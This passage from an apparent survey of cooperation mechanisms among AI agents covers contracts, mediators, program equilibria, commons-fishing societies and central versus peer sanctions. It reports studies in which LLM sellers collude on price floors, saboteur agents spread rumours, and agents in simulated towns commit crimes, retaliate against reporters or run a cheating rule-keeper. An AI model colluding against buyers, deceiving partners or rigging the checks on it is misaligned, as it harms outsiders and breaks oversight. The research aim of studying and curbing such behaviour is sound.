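Suppose the four members of Ana's public goods game sign a contract that requires anyone who contributes nothing to pay 5 tokens to each member who contributes everything. If Ana free rides while the others contribute everything, she earns 44 − 15 = 29 tokens, less than the 32 she would get by contributing. Punishment can also deter her, but it destroys tokens, while this payment only transfers them between members. If Ana doesn't sign and the others go ahead without her, she can still free ride and earn 44, so they should make the contract void unless everyone signs.

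A mediator can work without payments. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can each let a mediator choose their move. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by choosing a move directly.

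Mediation is even harder in groups. A mediator for Ana's group could contribute for all four members if they all hand over their decisions, and for nobody otherwise. One agent that never hands over its decision then stops cooperation for everyone. If the mediator instead contributes for the other three, the agent that refused earns 44. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator in *CoopEval*, and one such member would be enough to stop the group from cooperating under the first rule.

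In games with a contribution target, a group can protect itself against one unreliable member by aiming above it. Huynh and colleagues found that groups of different models that had contributed more than the target could absorb one agent's shortfall in the last round, while groups that had contributed exactly their share often failed. However, when nobody defects, everyone gives up more than necessary.

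Contracts worked best in *CoopEval* but did worse than plain messages in Ng and Shen's market, probably because the market's contracts took more steps. *CoopEval*'s players voted on one contract for one decision. Traders in the market had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange, and they completed 2,717 trades in 200 rounds, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. They also breached 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a fine of twice the value of a unit of goods. The mediator was free and took one step, and honest agents used it for 58% of trades.

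It did not protect them from rumours. The most effective saboteurs in Ng and Shen cited real trades and added claims nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. These rumours made honest agents trade less with one another and cut their earnings by 13%.

### Reading the other agent's program

In an open-source game, players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. Players' identities and track records matter less because a program can base its move on the opponent's code.

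The simplest cooperative program checks whether the opponent's code is identical to its own, cooperates if so and defects otherwise. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls it CliqueBot. Nobody can exploit it, but it is useless in a mixed population because even one extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect.

A more flexible program needs only two instructions:

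1. With a probability of 5%, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and make the same choice.

When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first again, and so on. After about 20 levels on average, one of the simulated programs cooperates because of its 5% chance of doing so. Each level above copies this, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the simulation shows a defection and the program defects in 95% of games. The defector averages 1.2 points, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating. The program can also cooperate with an opponent whose code is completely different, as long as that opponent cooperates.

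FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem lets them avoid waiting for each other forever. This result in logic says that if a system can prove that a statement is true provided that it is provable, then it can prove the statement. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is such a statement, so both find the proof and cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends this to programs with limited computing time and different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

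Different safeguards can still clash. FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody, and defectors can easily invade a population full of those. A stricter program could cooperate only with partners that defect against defectors. The strict program in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) requires this only with high probability, because the two-line program above is designed to cooperate with a defector sometimes. Without that allowance, the strict program would treat the two-line program, a reliable partner, as one that cooperates with everybody.

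Simulation also works poorly in groups. In a group of four, each program would have to simulate three others, each of which simulates three more. The process is certain to end only if each program cooperates without simulating anyone at least two thirds of the time, which would make free riding far too easy.

Language models can predict fairly well from a strategy's code whether it will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names removed and 84% with nearly every name in the code scrambled. A model that is wrong 12% of the time would still misjudge many partners.

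They also calculated which of three kinds of Kimi K2 agent would spread if higher earners were copied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their own score took over. So transparency does not guarantee cooperation, even between two players, and it helps only if an agent actually runs the code it shows.

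### Altruists, egoists and a vote

Groups can also make their own rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents fish from a shared lake. Each agent had to eat a fixed amount every round and could pay to punish others. Agents also saw how some of their peers were doing and voted on a common norm. A society ended when the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved.

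Among simple rule-based agents, the best mix of altruists and egoists depended on how fast the fish grew back. In the lake where fish grew back slowly, groups of altruists lasted longest, while selfish groups overfished. In the lake where fish multiplied three times as fast, groups split evenly between the two did best. Purely altruistic groups there caught too little and sometimes starved, whereas mixed groups had enough variety to find a good level of fishing.

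Language models followed this pattern only in part. A short opening statement, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", made each model altruistic or selfish. In the poor lake, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 lasted longer when altruistic, while smaller models failed early whatever their statement. In the rich lake, mixed groups were not consistently best, and the smaller models lasted longer when selfish. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival there, while the mix of attitudes explained only 2%.

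Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up for three of the models. Societies lasted 27 rounds on average when agents could vote but not see how their peers were doing, 18 when they could see this but not vote, and 16 when they could do neither. Learning from successful peers can spread overfishing, much as copying high earners made large anonymous groups selfish. No society combined different models or included an agent set to always ignore the vote, so it is unclear how much disobedience would break such a norm.

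### When cooperation harms outsiders

A mechanism for cooperation sustains whatever benefits its members, which among sellers may be high prices. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight sellers each had a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising their own profit. In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller and competition drives the price down almost to cost. The sellers in the experiment agreed on price floors by round 3 when they had a private channel, and matched prices to the penny through the public listings when they did not.

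As early as round 1, one agent with access to the private channel wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Anthropic doesn't report final prices, so the cost to buyers is unknown.

In theory, collusion is harder with more sellers. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round instead of 1/*n* of it in every round. If undercutting ends the high price for good, *n* sellers can sustain that price when the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 67% for three sellers and 88% for eight. In this model, the public listings help sellers collude, because they can see at once who has cut the price. Buyers need the same listings to compare offers, so hiding them is not an obvious remedy.

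Sellers won't punish one another for charging too much, and if they punish anyone, it will be a seller who cuts prices, so buyers need protection from outside the group. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a central regulator in a market where two agents repeatedly chose how much of several products to supply and could keep prices up by dividing the products between them. The regulator applied published penalties based on public market data. Severe collusion fell from 50% of 90 runs to 5.6%. A ban written into the agents' prompts did not reliably help. Three of the six pairings combined different models, but the figures pool all six, so they don't show whether the mixed pairs responded equally well.

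### Should members or a central body punish?

The main argument for a central body is that it limits revenge, because members can't easily retaliate against it. It also prevents members from leaving the punishing to each other. In the human experiment *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) found that punishment by peers failed to stop free riding, but that groups sustained cooperation when members could transfer their power to punish to others. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave that power to those who did. In Ng and Shen's market, honest agents earned nearly twice as much under the regulator as under peer sanctions.

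Centralising punishment does not improve the information behind it, so a central judge who misreads a contribution punishes the wrong member, just as a peer would. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports that a single punisher stopped the punishment of cooperators but did not raise cooperation when information was noisy.

The effectiveness of central punishment may depend on how the authority was chosen. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment was more effective than central punishment, and a study that found the reverse when the group had elected the authority. *Punishment* also describes voting and consensus as ways to make sanctions legitimate. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) point out in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* that arguments for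 central punishment usually assume a legitimate authority. In their experiment, groups tacitly left punishment to their strongest member, even when that member lost by punishing. AI agents might submit to an authority less readily, since o1-mini mostly chose the group without sanctions in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Among people, contributors suffered the least antisocial punishment in countries with a strong rule of law, so central sanctions may work best where people already trust the courts.

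Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested how well sanctions deter crime in towns of Grok agents. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and the town automatically punished offenders once it had proof. When the only evidence came from witnesses, 42% of reports were proved, compared with 92% when the town kept a signed record of every action. The towns with the signed record had fewer crimes (118 against 154), but their prompts also told agents that every reported crime would be proved, so the warning may explain part of the difference.

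Crime still brought agents a net gain in influence. By the researchers' estimate, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. To make intimidation a net loss, they would have had to report more than 38% of crimes even with certain proof, and 78% with witnesses alone. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed another crime one hour of game time later, perhaps because this agent's prompt asked it to create conflict. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them, so a central body that relies on reports can leave those who report exposed to revenge.

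Blocking harmful actions in advance worked much better. In eight runs, the software refused all 124 attempted crimes. Blocking doesn't depend on an agent's model, goals or fear of punishment, but it works only for actions that a rule can identify beforehand, such as theft. Software can't easily tell whether a message is a lie. When another version of the rule allowed a limited number of intimidations, agents in one run used them up and then started punching people.

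### Who checks the central body?

In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, the host, administer the town's rules. When the host was honest, nobody committed a crime. They then programmed the host to cheat by letting its own agents offend, deleting the evidence and filing false reports. Its agents committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 genuine complaints and upheld all 55 false ones, punishing an innocent agent each time.

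The other organisations' agents did not protect themselves. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although no complaint had ever succeeded. They could have proposed removing the host's agents but never did. People would probably have to discover such a host themselves.

The alternative was a shared record that each organisation checked independently. An action went ahead only if both other organisations accepted it, and an agent was convicted only if every organisation except its own agreed. With this system, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in five runs. The researchers were testing their own design, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

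The result covers only the case where one of the three organisations is dishonest. If two colluded, they could convict the third's agents of anything. A single dishonest organisation could also block legitimate actions by refusing to accept them, but the programmed host never tried this.
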